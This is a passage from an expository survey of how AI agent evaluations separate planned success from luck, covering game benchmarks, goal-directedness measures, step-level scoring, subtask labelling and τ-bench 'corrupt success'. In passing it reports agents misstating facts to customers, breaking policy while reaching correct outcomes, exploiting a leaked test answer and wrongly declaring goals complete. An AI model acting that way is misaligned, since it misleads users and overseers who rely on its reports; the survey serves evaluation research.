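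A model that remembers a walkthrough still has to plan. Cui and colleagues found that earlier models also began sequences they remembered, but fell into unproductive loops after the first death or unexpected event. GPT-6 Astra usually got back to the remembered sequence and continued. To do that, it had to work out how its situation differed from the one the walkthrough assumed, and which actions would remove the difference. Its score is therefore evidence of some planning, but not of discovering how the games work. Even with remembered walkthroughs, it never reached the maximum score in 29 of the 54 games. In 21 of those, a walkthrough reaches the maximum within the same 500 steps.

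A test can also leak its own solutions. In early runs of the drone game, the software accidentally showed agents the name of the hidden scenario, which could reveal the trap. Depending on the model, agents repeated the name in their final reports in 20 to 62 per cent of trials. In those trials, seeing the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 points, more than the gap between a random design and the best agent in the corrected test. Chen and colleagues removed the name before collecting their main results.

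### Averages over unlike games

An average score can hide large differences in how much planning the games require. In the latest results from Cui and colleagues, the strongest models score near the maximum on four of the five TALES suites and do poorly on the fifth.

| Suite | Games | Average walkthrough (steps) | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.4 | Walkthrough after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
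| TextWorld | 10 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 41.7 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Jericho | 54 | 87.2 | 22.8 | 16.9 | 58.2 |
| All games | 122 | | 64.2 | 61.3 | 81.5 |

Every game counts equally in the total, so an agent that got full marks on the first four suites and nothing on Jericho, the suite with the long games, would still score 55.7, less than nine points behind Claude Fable 5. The perfect scores are also weaker evidence of planning than they seem. An ALFWorld game, for example, takes fewer than six steps on average with a walkthrough, so an agent can finish it without looking very far ahead.

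The Jericho scores have a different problem, because nearly all runs hit the 100-step limit before the game was over. At that point, an agent in the middle of a good plan can have the same score as one that has run out of ideas. Cui and colleagues looked at what the agents were doing near the limit and gave seven models 300 steps instead of 100. Most unfinished runs had already stalled, but some of the strongest models gained up to 16.4 points with the extra steps, so their 100-step scores partly reflected the limit.

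### Abilities that an agent does not use

The errors so far have mostly been in the agent's favor, but a score can also understate what an agent can do, and not only because of a poor harness. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's ability from its use of that ability. They call a model goal-directed to the extent that it uses its abilities to reach the goal it was given.

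In one of their tasks, the model has three to five blocks of unknown height and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of around 10 per cent. The sensible approach is to measure every block several times, average the results and stack the two tallest.

To find out how well a model could do this, the team first gave it only the measuring part. The model had to state the height of one block after as many measurements as it wanted, and the team recorded its errors. Then they simulated the full task. For each set of blocks, the simulation added errors drawn from the model's own record to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and noted the real height of that tower. The average over 10,000 simulations estimates what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully in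 the full task as it did in the small one. The team also simulated picking two blocks at random. The measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

Suppose there are five blocks with heights spread evenly between 5 and 10 centimetres. A tower of two random blocks is 15 centimetres tall on average. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17.4 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.2 (both figures are invented), its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (17.4 − 15), or 0.5. Goal-directedness differs from a score because a model that measures badly can still get 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

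The same imperfect score can come from a weak model that does its best or a stronger one that doesn't. All the models tested took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. When the task was to build two towers of similar height despite random disturbances, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to what their abilities allowed.

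These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still useful. Its main weakness for studying planning is that it assumes the model knows how the parts of the task fit together. If a model can measure blocks but doesn't realize that it should measure them to build a tall tower, it gets a low value because of bad planning rather than lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. That assumption would be much less safe in an unfamiliar game, where finding the approach is most of the difficulty. The measure also works only on tasks that divide neatly into parts, and it averages over many runs, so it cannot identify a lucky one.

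### Scoring single moves

Another approach is to judge each move by what the agent could have known when it made it. This is difficult in an unfamiliar game, because a move that achieves nothing may be a mistake or a reasonable way to learn. Cui and colleagues wrote programs to detect repeated failed commands and references to objects that weren't there. They did not try to detect bad strategy automatically, because whether a strategy is bad depends on what the agent already knows.

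*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using a very simple world. The agent moves around a grid and learns what a cell contains only by stepping on it. Some cells hold tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete others first. When the agent finds a task, the program shows which tasks come before and after it, but not where they are. The tasks have meaningless labels such as "QAK6", so the agent cannot use everyday knowledge to guess how they are related, as it could with a key and a door.

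At any moment, there are two kinds of useful destination. One is an unvisited cell next to explored territory, where the agent might discover something (exploration). The other is a task that the agent has already found and is now ready to complete (exploitation). The scoring rule has four cases:

- If no known task is ready, the agent should explore.
- If the final task is ready, the agent should go straight to it.
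- If another task is ready and there is nothing left to explore, the agent should go to that task.
- If another task is ready and there are still cells to explore, the agent may do either.

A move is an error if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This isn't strict enough when there are several destinations, because an agent could walk back and forth forever and always be getting closer to something. The rule therefore also looks at the path since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task. It calculates

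*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*,

where *c* is the number of closed loops in the path, *e* counts every crossing of the same connection between two cells beyond the second, and *n* counts every visit to the same cell beyond the second. If there are several destinations and a move makes *S* go up, it is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. An agent shuttling between two neighbouring cells commits an error on its third crossing. Turning back once is allowed, because even a good explorer has to leave dead ends.

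Park and colleagues tested 13 models and found that those with fewer exploration errors completed many more games. On a logarithmic scale, exploration errors accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in success between models, and exploitation errors for less than 1 per cent. Part of this follows from the design, since an agent that never finds the necessary tasks can't complete them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every game, but Gemini explored more in the second half of a run. In one example, Claude walked back through cells it already knew when an equally short route would have shown it new ones. These differences appear in the move-by-move record but not in the success rates.

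This rule comes closer to measuring planning than the final score does. It can detect aimless wandering before a lucky find, and it does not require the agent to follow one correct route. But it is designed to catch only moves that no reasonable strategy would include, so a move that it does not count as an error may still be unplanned. For example, the agent may have moved toward a ready task by chance. The rule also never counts entering a new cell or completing a task as an error, whatever the agent's reason. It uses only the map and the moves, so it could not tell the two runs of the key game apart either.

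## Subtasks and reference routes set by the evaluator

A map and a list of moves do not show which part of a task an agent was working on. An evaluator who knows the task can add some of that information by dividing the task into parts in advance or comparing the run with other routes that worked.

### What a completed subtask shows

An evaluator divides a task by picking intermediate results that the final result depends on and giving each a true-or-false condition. For the key game, the conditions could be that the player holds the key, that the door is open and that the player stands on the exit.

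In *OSWORLD-PRO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to agents that operate a desktop computer. In one example, the agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. These four subtasks have a fixed order, since the agent can't title the slide before adding it. According to their guidelines, every subtask should contribute to the goal, no two should overlap, and together they should cover the whole goal.

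An agent can meet such a condition without aiming at it, as the two runs of the key game showed. Smaller subtasks don't help. If an evaluator also requires the player to have stood next to the key, both runs still pass, because anyone who picks up the key must have stood next to it one move earlier. A long chain of subtasks is harder to complete by luck than a single one, as with the three chests, but completing one is evidence about the run as a whole, not about any particular subtask.

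### Marking the reasoning separately from the move

An evaluator can also question the agent before it moves and check the answers. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) does this with 17 language models in eight games, including Pong, Connect Four and Texas hold'em poker. Each game has two or three questions whose answers a program can compute from the current position. In Surround, for example, two players steer lines that keep growing, and a player who runs into a wall or a line loses. Before each move, the model has to report what is in the four neighbouring cells, list the open moves, and say whether those moves lead to a path of at least ten empty cells. The program scores these answers separately from the result of the match.

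Each model therefore gets one score for its answers, from 0 to 1, and another for its results, from −1 to 1. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. GPT-4o did best, averaging 0.52 for answers and 0.42 for results, while a player choosing random moves averaged −0.40 for results. Models with better answers generally had better results, but the exceptions are more useful here.

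In Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best answers of any model (0.97) but scored only 0.12 for results. Lin and colleagues reviewed its games and found that it predicted the ball's position accurately but kept centring its paddle there, despite the prompt's instruction to use the paddle's corner. Because the game skips frames, the paddle sometimes could not stop in the right place, so it moved back and forth around the target and missed the ball.

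The opposite happened in poker. Gemini-Pro scored 0.10 for answers but 0.40 for results, slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.70 and 0.37. The paper does not explain this. Gemini-Pro may have benefited from cautious opponents, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often folded even when they could have stayed in the hand for free. A player can win chips from such opponents without judging its own cards correctly.

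Before the third move in the key game, an evaluator could ask the agent what opens the door. An agent that expects the door to open when pushed would probably give a wrong answer and pick up the key on its next move, which would be good evidence of an accident. But the agent also learns from the question that something has to open the door. When a player is supposed to discover a game's rules, a well-chosen question can give away most of the solution.

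Lin and colleagues give the model more help than that, because their prompts also contain the rules and strategy advice from guides for human players. With these prompts, GPT-4o won 18 of 20 tic-tac-toe games against a copy that was asked only for a move. The added text clearly changed how the model played, but the comparison cannot show whether the model used its answers to the questions or just followed the advice. Their test is therefore better at measuring whether a model can carry out a plan than whether it can make one.

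### Labelling what each step was for

Wang and colleagues do not show the agent their subtasks. The agent gets only the overall goal, and people judge afterwards what each step was for. The benchmark has 305 tasks with 2,814 subtasks. A language model drafted the subtasks, and people corrected them and left out tasks whose parts did not depend on one another. The annotators then worked through recorded runs, which averaged 55 steps, and answered four questions about each step:

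- Which subtask, if any, is the agent working toward?
- Is it possible to complete that subtask in this environment?
- Does the step make observable progress on it?
- Does the step complete it for the first time?

This took between 5 and 20 hours per task and produced 67,264 labels. A reviewer also labelled each run without seeing the first annotator's work. The table shows how well the two agreed, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The other two columns score a person and the best model judge against the human labels using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that gives the rarer answer as much weight as the common one.

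| Label | Agreement between two people (kappa) | Person (macro-F1) | Best model judge (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasibility | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completion | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly matched people at identifying the target and the moment of completion but was almost 20 points behind on progress. Wang and colleagues suspect that progress and feasibility are more subjective. If a step adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug, for example, a judge could reasonably count it as progress or not. The model was also too optimistic about feasibility, calling the target infeasible in 5.1 per cent of cases, compared with 15.3 per cent for people.

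The target label comes closer to recording an aim than anything a program can read from the state of a game, and annotators agreed on it almost perfectly. But the guidelines made the choice easy, because annotators could select only the subtask that the previous step had targeted, the next one on the list, or none. They also saw the agent's written reasoning, in which it often states its aim. In one example, the agent writes that it needs to open a certain folder and then double-clicks. The label is therefore only as reliable as the agent's description of its actions.

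The labels also cannot mark a success as accidental. Suppose an annotator applies them to the agent that heads for the door and crosses the key's cell on the way. If the annotator decides that the third move targets the door, the labels don't show that the agent now has the key, because completion is recorded only for the targeted subtask. If the annotator selects the key instead, perhaps because it comes first on the list, the accident is recorded as an intended success. An evaluator could fix this by recording completion for every subtask and then looking for steps that completed one subtask while targeting another.

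Completing every subtask also doesn't mean that a run was purposeful throughout. When Wang and colleagues used the model judge to test newer agents, Claude Opus 5 completed all the feasible subtasks in 75.7 per cent of tasks. In one run where it completed everything, it got stuck several times, once spending 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol used 4.9 steps for each subtask it completed, Claude Sonnet 5 used 9.9 and MiniMax M3 used 21.2.

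The completed subtasks may still have been intentional, since an agent can click around aimlessly for 59 steps, notice what it has overlooked and then finish the subtask on purpose. Some of the steps without progress may not have been aimless, because the guidelines usually don't count checking one's work as progress. The figures on progress also depend on a model judge that is much less reliable at labelling progress than at labelling targets and completion.

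### Comparing a run with routes that worked

An evaluator can also specify how the agent should proceed. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, wrote a checklist of recommended steps for each of 20 research questions. They were concerned that an agent might reach a correct answer through a shortcut or errors that happen to cancel out. One question was how many points drivers older than 28 scored in a particular Formula One race. Its checklist includes looking up the race calendar, naming the right race and using a code interpreter to add up the points.

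On this question, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 on the checklist but picked the wrong drivers and got the wrong answer. GPT-4.1 answered correctly but scored 84. It lost all 16 points for adding up the numbers itself instead of running code, which Gritta and colleagues had made mandatory. Skipping that step isn't evidence of luck, because an agent that can add a few small numbers doesn't need a tool to do so on purpose. The requirement may still be sensible for an agent that handles important calculations.

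The four-stage method in *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) takes the recommended route from successful runs instead of having the researchers write it. Eight models worked as coding agents on 60 tasks, each a real bug to fix in open-source software. A run counted as successful if the final code passed a set of tests.

First, a program sorts every step of a run into exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing), verification (testing and checking) or orchestration (notes and bookkeeping). The label can depend on earlier steps. For example, reading a file usually counts as exploration, but it counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file. Five software engineers and two language models labelled a sample of 200 steps and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.933. Where they reached a consensus, the program matched it on 93.8 per cent of steps.

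Second, the program merges five passing runs of the same task into one graph. If two runs begin by reading the same part of the same file, they share the first node, and if they then edit different functions, the graph branches. Every path from start to finish is a route that worked. The graph used to score a run never includes that run. Only 47 tasks had enough passing runs, which left 1,136 passing runs to score.

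Third, the program compares the run with the graph and calculates a quality score,

*q* = 0.25*C* + 0.25*H* + 0.18*S* + 0.12*W* + 0.10*A* + 0.10*P*,

in which every term goes from 0 to 100. *C* is the share of the best-matching path that the run covers, and *A* measures whether it visits the graph's steps in roughly the right order. *S* is the share of the path's stages (such as exploration) that the run matches at least once, and *W* measures how similar the order of stages is. *P* is 100 if the run passed and 0 if it failed. *H*, the coherence of the run, is

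*H* = 100 × *F* / (*F* + *B*) × (1 − *R* / *T*),

where *F* counts moves forward, such as from exploring to editing, *B* counts moves back to an earlier stage, *R* counts blind retries, and *T* counts all transitions from one step to the next. A run with six moves forward, two back and four blind retries among twelve transitions has a coherence of 50.

Fourth, passing runs that score at least 70 count as "Ideal", those from 47 up to 70 as "Solid", and those below 47 as "Lucky Passes". Every run that passes gets 10 points for doing so, so a Lucky Pass earns fewer than 37 points for everything else.

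By this measure, 229 of the 1,136 passing runs were Ideal, 785 were Solid and 122 (10.7 per cent) were Lucky Passes. The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. Every model's rank changes when the models are ranked by the average quality of their passing runs instead of by pass rate.

| Model | Pass rate (%) | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Lucky Passes (% of passes) |
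|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 3 | 6 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6 | 4 | 7 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9 | 5 | 8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9 | 6 | 5 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 7 | 4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 | 8 | 3 | 4.1 |

GPT-4o rises from last place to third when the models are ranked by quality. This ranking stayed the same when Sahoo and colleagues compared the models on only the 22 tasks that all eight had solved at least once. They made this comparison to check whether GPT-4o rose because it had solved only the easy tasks and solved them neatly.

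### How lucky the Lucky Passes were

The program also sorts the Lucky Passes into five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Runs | What typically happens |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | The agent keeps trying until something passes |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | The agent fixes part of the problem, and the tests miss the rest |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent finds a fix within eight steps and never tests it |
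| Divergent but valid | 15 | The agent takes a legitimate route that is unlike the reference |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent searches at great length and without focus |

Most of these descriptions are compatible with an intended success, most clearly those of the minimal runs. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19, and Sahoo and colleagues describe the model as skilled enough to find the right fix but too confident to check it. Skipping the test is risky, but an agent that goes straight to the faulty line and corrects it has probably not succeeded by chance.

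The excessive explorers all ran on GPT-4.1. In one case, the agent made a one-line fix at step 6, ran the tests successfully at step 43, and then spent another 57 steps reading the same directories. Most of the disorder came after the success and so cannot have caused it.

Brute force, in the sense of trying one edit after another with no idea which will work, is much more like luck and gives at best an exploratory success. But the program also applied the label "brute force" to a run by GPT-5.2-Codex in which there is little reason to think that the edit was a guess. The agent wasted effort searching the wrong directory first, but then it found the right file, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, made a single edit, and ran the script and further tests.

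The score penalises runs that diverge from the reference. A passing run with perfect coherence but no resemblance to the reference in its actions or stages gets 25 points for coherence and 10 for passing, and this total of 35 makes it a Lucky Pass. If it goes through the same stages in the same order as the reference, it can get another 30 points and count as Solid. These stage points protect many unusual routes from being labelled lucky. About 53 per cent of all passing runs were efficient but atypical.

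The protection isn't complete, however. GPT-5.2-Codex solved another task by reproducing the bug, fixing it and testing the fix, but scored 37 because it had covered only 11.3 per cent of the reference. Sahoo and colleagues call such runs the least concerning and report that the rate of Lucky Passes is 9.4 per cent without them. That correction is rough, because the category for these runs, "divergent but valid", holds whatever the other rules don't classify.

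The cutoff has a weak basis. In a pilot study, the team found that a value of 46.4 best separated passing from failing runs on a different score, which used other weights and gave no points for passing. They rounded the value up to 47 and applied it to *q*. This procedure does not locate a boundary between skill and luck. The choice of reference runs also affects the rate of Lucky Passes, which fell from 10.7 to 8.3 per cent when the team rebuilt the graphs from other passing runs and left out runs by the model being scored.

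The best candidates for truly accidental success come from a single task, a bug in a Python library called Requests, which accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes. In one passing run, GPT-5.3-Codex read some files and wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library. GPT-4.1 passed the same task after 34 steps of reading and searching, also without an edit. Unless the record is missing something, the tests passed for a reason unrelated to the agents' work. The program filed these runs under incomplete implementation and brute force, which implies that the agents made a poor fix, although they apparently made none.

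The score can also miss accidental successes. An agent may read the right files, make an edit that works for a reason it has misunderstood, and then test it. This orderly process gets a high score because the program does not check the agent's reasons. "Lucky Pass" therefore means a passing run with a disorderly, very short or unusual process. The label helps in choosing which runs to inspect, but the figure of 10.7 per cent does not estimate how often agents succeed by luck.

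### Corrupt success

Customer service is a useful test of process because the agent has explicit rules to follow. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses τ-bench, in which an agent for an airline or a shop talks to a customer played by another language model. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The benchmark judges success mainly by whether the database ends up with the right changes and no others.

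Cao and colleagues call a success corrupt if the agent reached the correct final state but broke a rule on the way. A GPT-5 judge reads each conversation and answers six yes-or-no questions:

- Did the agent's actions comply with the policy?
- Did it describe the policy accurately?
- Did it do what it said it did?
- Did it report the data from its tools correctly?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
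- Did it answer the customer's questions?

Each answer is 1 or 0, and so is the benchmark's own result. The gated result is the product of all seven numbers, so a single 0 turns a success into a failure. This is strict, since an agent that independently passed each of the six checks 95 per cent of the time would pass all six only about 74 per cent of the time. The gate also treats a small misstatement the same as an unauthorized payment.

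| Domain | Model | Success rate | Success rate after the gates | Successes removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27 |
| Shop | Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56 |
| Shop | Mistral Large 3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27 |
| Airline | Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38 |
| Airline | Mistral Large 3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78 |

In the shop, Mistral Large 3 succeeds more often than Kimi K2 Thinking before the gates and less often after them. The researchers read all 131 airline conversations that the judge had called corrupt and agreed with it in 124. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but this check doesn't measure how many violations it missed.

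A corrupt success is usually not an accident. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, moved a customer to exactly the flights the task required but told him that the second one left at 5 p.m., when its own search had returned 11 p.m. The agent meant to change the booking, and its false statement played no part in the change. The gates can also miss accidents because, as Cao and colleagues point out, their method cannot detect flawed reasoning that happens to produce correct output. An agent that mistakes the key for a switch could pass all six checks as long as it never mentioned switches.

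While reading these conversations, however, the researchers found faults in τ-bench that do produce accidental successes. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asks to cancel her ticket, then to change the flight and add insurance. The airline's policy allows none of these. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered to book her a new flight for 186 dollars, which the policy allows. The customer accepted, but the model playing her put the marker that ends the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not make the booking.

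The database was therefore unchanged, and GPT-5 got full marks. If the conversation had lasted one more turn, the agent would have booked the flight and scored zero. The task's specific conditions require only that the agent leave the original reservation alone, which a new booking would satisfy. But τ-bench also compares the whole database with an expected version, and whoever wrote the task had not considered that the agent might legitimately sell the customer another ticket. The agent intended its refusals, but it was not trying to produce the final state that earned the marks.

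Tasks like this are also easy to pass by accident. When the correct outcome is an unchanged database, an agent that does nothing passes the database check. The judge did flag the conversation, partly because GPT-5 never made the booking the customer had confirmed, but the researchers had to read the transcript to find out why.

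## Subtasks the agent writes for itself

When an evaluator writes the subtasks, they reflect the evaluator's idea of the task, and the agent may complete one without sharing that idea. The agent can instead write down its goal before it acts, much as scientists sometimes register a hypothesis before they run an experiment. The evaluator can then compare the outcome with that goal.

### Keeping the log

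Before it starts to play, the agent writes down its current subtask, how it will know that the subtask is done, and what it expects its next actions to do. The harness stores this entry with a time stamp. The agent adds another entry whenever it finishes, drops or changes a subtask. A subtask counts as open from the turn the agent writes it until the turn the agent closes or replaces it.

In the key game, an agent with a good plan might write this before its first move:

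- Subtask: get the key.
- Done when: I am holding it.
- Expected: two moves up and one right will take me to the key, and I will pick it up.

The agent that ignores the key might write that its subtask is to reach the top-right corner and that it expects to need six moves. After the run, the evaluator lists the required steps, notes the turn when each occurred, and checks whether the subtask open then covers it. Both agents pick up the key on their third move, but the agent heading for the corner has no open subtask that covers the pick-up, while the other agent does.

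The completion condition and the expectation help with harder cases. An agent that mistakes the key for a floor switch may write that the subtask is done when the door unlocks, which shows that it misunderstands what the key is. The agent that thinks the key is one column to the right of its actual position does pick it up while "get the key" is the open subtask. But it needed three moves instead of the four it expected, so the success did not come about as planned. An agent that steps onto an unfamiliar shape to see what happens can write that as its subtask and leave the expectation blank, which marks the result as exploratory.

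Deciding whether a subtask covers a step takes some judgement. When annotators labelled computer tasks for Wang and colleagues, they could mark a step as serving more than one subtask, or none, and the same flexibility makes sense here. Whoever matches subtasks to steps should first decide from the log alone which required steps each entry covers, because someone who already knows that the agent got the key will tend to read a vague entry as a plan to get it.

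There are four possible outcomes for each required step.

| Matching subtask open? | Step achieved? | What it suggests | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Intended success | An accident that happened while the subtask was open |
| No | Yes | Accidental or exploratory success | The step was too routine to write down |
| Yes | No | The agent knew what to do but could not do it | The run ended too early |
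| No | No | The agent did not know about the step | The agent never got far enough to need it |

The last two rows get the same game score, but an agent that writes "get the key" and then spends thirty turns walking into a wall has understood more than one that never mentions the key. Counting these failed attempts can also help establish when a player understood a rule.

### Correcting for chance

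Suppose 20 required steps occur over several runs, 14 of them while a matching subtask is open. That is 70 per cent, but some accidents will happen to fall while a matching subtask is open. Suppose such a subtask is open on half of all turns. If the steps had fallen on random turns, 10 of the 20 would have matched. The corrected agreement is

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

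This has the same form as Cohen's kappa and can be read as an estimate of the share of steps that were intended. If 8 of the 20 steps were intended and 12 were accidents, about 6 of the accidents would occur under a matching subtask, making 14 matches in all. The calculation can't identify which 8 of the 14 were intended.

Twenty steps is also a small sample. If every step were an accident with an even chance of matching, 14 or more would still match about 6 per cent of the time.

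The correction assumes that accidents fall evenly over turns, which is often false. An agent looking for a key tends to search where keys are, so it is more likely to walk over one by accident during the search than at other times. If accidents are twice as likely on turns with a matching subtask open, two-thirds of them will match instead of half, and the corrected agreement drops from 0.40 to 0.10. The error can also go the other way, for example if most accidents happen while the agent is wandering with no particular subtask.

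For a more realistic baseline, the evaluator compares the steps of one run with the logs of the same agent's other runs on that level and counts how many still match. This accounts for habits, such as always looking for items early on. However, an agent that makes the same good plan every time will also match its other logs, so the method can deny it credit it deserves.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea to test whether models choose a kind of plan that suits the task. Three models could choose a fixed list of steps, a list that they revise as they go, a hierarchy of subgoals, or several competing plans. The team shuffled each model's choices among the tasks 5,000 times and calculated how often the agent would have succeeded with each shuffle. The real choices did not do reliably better than the shuffled ones. The models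 may have preferred some kinds of plan regardless of the task.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers have used parts of this procedure since at least 2023, when Tsai, Zhou and colleagues tested ChatGPT on *Zork I* in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* The team fed ChatGPT a correct walkthrough one step at a time, rather than having it play, and asked for a single next goal after each step. They judged only 17 of its 70 answers to be good. In one good answer, it suggested finding a way into a house after the player had found the front door and windows boarded up. More often it named the next action, such as examining a sword, without the reason for it. Once, it proposed climbing back up a cliff that the player had just climbed down.

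The test measured whether ChatGPT could work out the purpose of moves taken from a walkthrough. Since ChatGPT had not chosen these moves, a good answer could not show that a goal had led to them.

In *AgentKit* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2024), the agent set its own goals and acted on them while playing *Crafter*, a survival game with 22 achievements such as collecting wood and making tools. It wrote three subgoals in the order it meant to complete them, each with a completion criterion, and checked at every step whether they needed updating. It also compared the result of each action with what it had expected.

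In one run, the agent set out to reach a tree, got there by step 6 and changed its plan to collecting wood and building a table. Its instructions did not include how much wood a table needs. It tried with one piece, noticed that no table had appeared, concluded that it needed more wood, and had built the table by step 11. A score would record only that the agent built a table, while the log also shows that it intended to build the table, was wrong about how much wood it needed and corrected the mistake.

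The results also include a score that accidents probably raised. A rival agent, SPRING, scored 27.3 per cent on *Crafter*'s main measure, compared with AgentKit's 20.6, although AgentKit collected slightly more reward. That measure favors agents that unlock many different achievements, even if they unlock some only rarely. Wu and colleagues observed that SPRING tended to unlock minor achievements, such as eating a plant, at random. Matching SPRING's achievements to stated subgoals would be a good way to test that observation.

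In *INTERINTENT* (2024), Liu, Anand and colleagues scored how well models chose intentions separately from how well they acted on them. The models played *Avalon*, a game of discussion and voting in which some players secretly try to make the group's missions fail. Before speaking, each model chose two or three intentions from a fixed list, such as casting doubt on someone who had been on a failed mission. Human annotators found 87.5 per cent of GPT-3.5's choices and 88.8 per cent of GPT-4's reasonable, meaning consistent with the facts, the player's role and its other intentions. But they judged that only 47.5 per cent of GPT-3.5's responses and 64.8 per cent of GPT-4's followed those intentions well.

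A fixed list makes intentions easy to compare, but it also lets a model pick a sensible item it would never have thought of itself. The ratings of how well the models followed their intentions were also rough, with agreement between annotators (kappa) of only about 0.5.

All these results come from ChatGPT in 2023 and from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that newer models have long since overtaken. They are poor evidence about current agents, but the test designs are still useful.

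### Whether agents follow their plans

An agent with a good plan may still fail to carry it out. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents plans based on experts' annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. With these plans, GPT-5-nano completed every subgoal in only 38.5 per cent of cases and succeeded at 36.4 per cent of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. The agent often knew what it was supposed to do next and failed anyway, as in the third row of the table above. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse, succeeding at 29.2 and 17.3 per cent of tasks. All three are small, inexpensive models. A language model judged whether they had completed each subgoal, so the exact figures are uncertain.

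Oota and colleagues had agents write a plan, then included it in their prompt. The agents chose their actions one at a time and could ignore the plan. A program checked whether they carried out the planned steps in order, allowing other actions in between. On household tasks in a text world, web tasks from Mind2Web, and software bugs, agents kept to their plans in 12 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. (The paper's summary gives 22 to 45 per cent, which leaves out the lowest result.) On another set of web tasks, the figure was 42 to 68 per cent.

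In the household tasks, agents kept to 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. Successes that departed from the plan were not necessarily accidental. An agent that finds a mug sooner than expected should skip the rest of its search, but the program would count that as a departure. A log that the agent updates as it plays is fairer than a plan written once at the start, because it records changes of mind when they happen.

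The study also found that freely written plans are hard to match to runs. Two people who judged 100 runs agreed on 71 per cent of them, with a kappa of only 0.35. The annotators for Wang and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, but they chose from a short, ordered list. An evaluator who uses self-defined subtasks should have at least two people match them to runs, and should report how well those people agree.

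Even a clear match may not be due to the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents fixed software bugs. The standard plan told them to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Without the plan, agents running on Devstral-small, one of the four models studied, still went through these stages in most runs. When the plan told them to reproduce the bug after fixing it, they usually still reproduced it first. If an agent's log contains only steps that it always takes, a match with the plan is weak evidence that the plan guided its play.

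### Goals declared complete in Pokémon

An agent that keeps its own log can also be wrong about whether it has finished a subtask. Since early 2025, an Anthropic employee has streamed the company's Claude models playing *Pokémon Red*. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a blog post from the stream's early days, describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost a battle in a cave maze and the game returned it to an earlier healing station. Claude concluded that it had got through the maze and deleted its notes on the route.

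Part of the difficulty is that a player is outside the cave both after getting through it and after being sent back. A better completion condition would name the town on the other side. The evaluator should also check the condition against the game's own data, as the drone game's survival rate, rather than the agent's claim of victory, showed whether a design worked. This matters because an agent's perception can be biased towards success. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* reports that the model was especially prone to seeing what it was looking for, and once mistook a grey wall for the elevator it needed.

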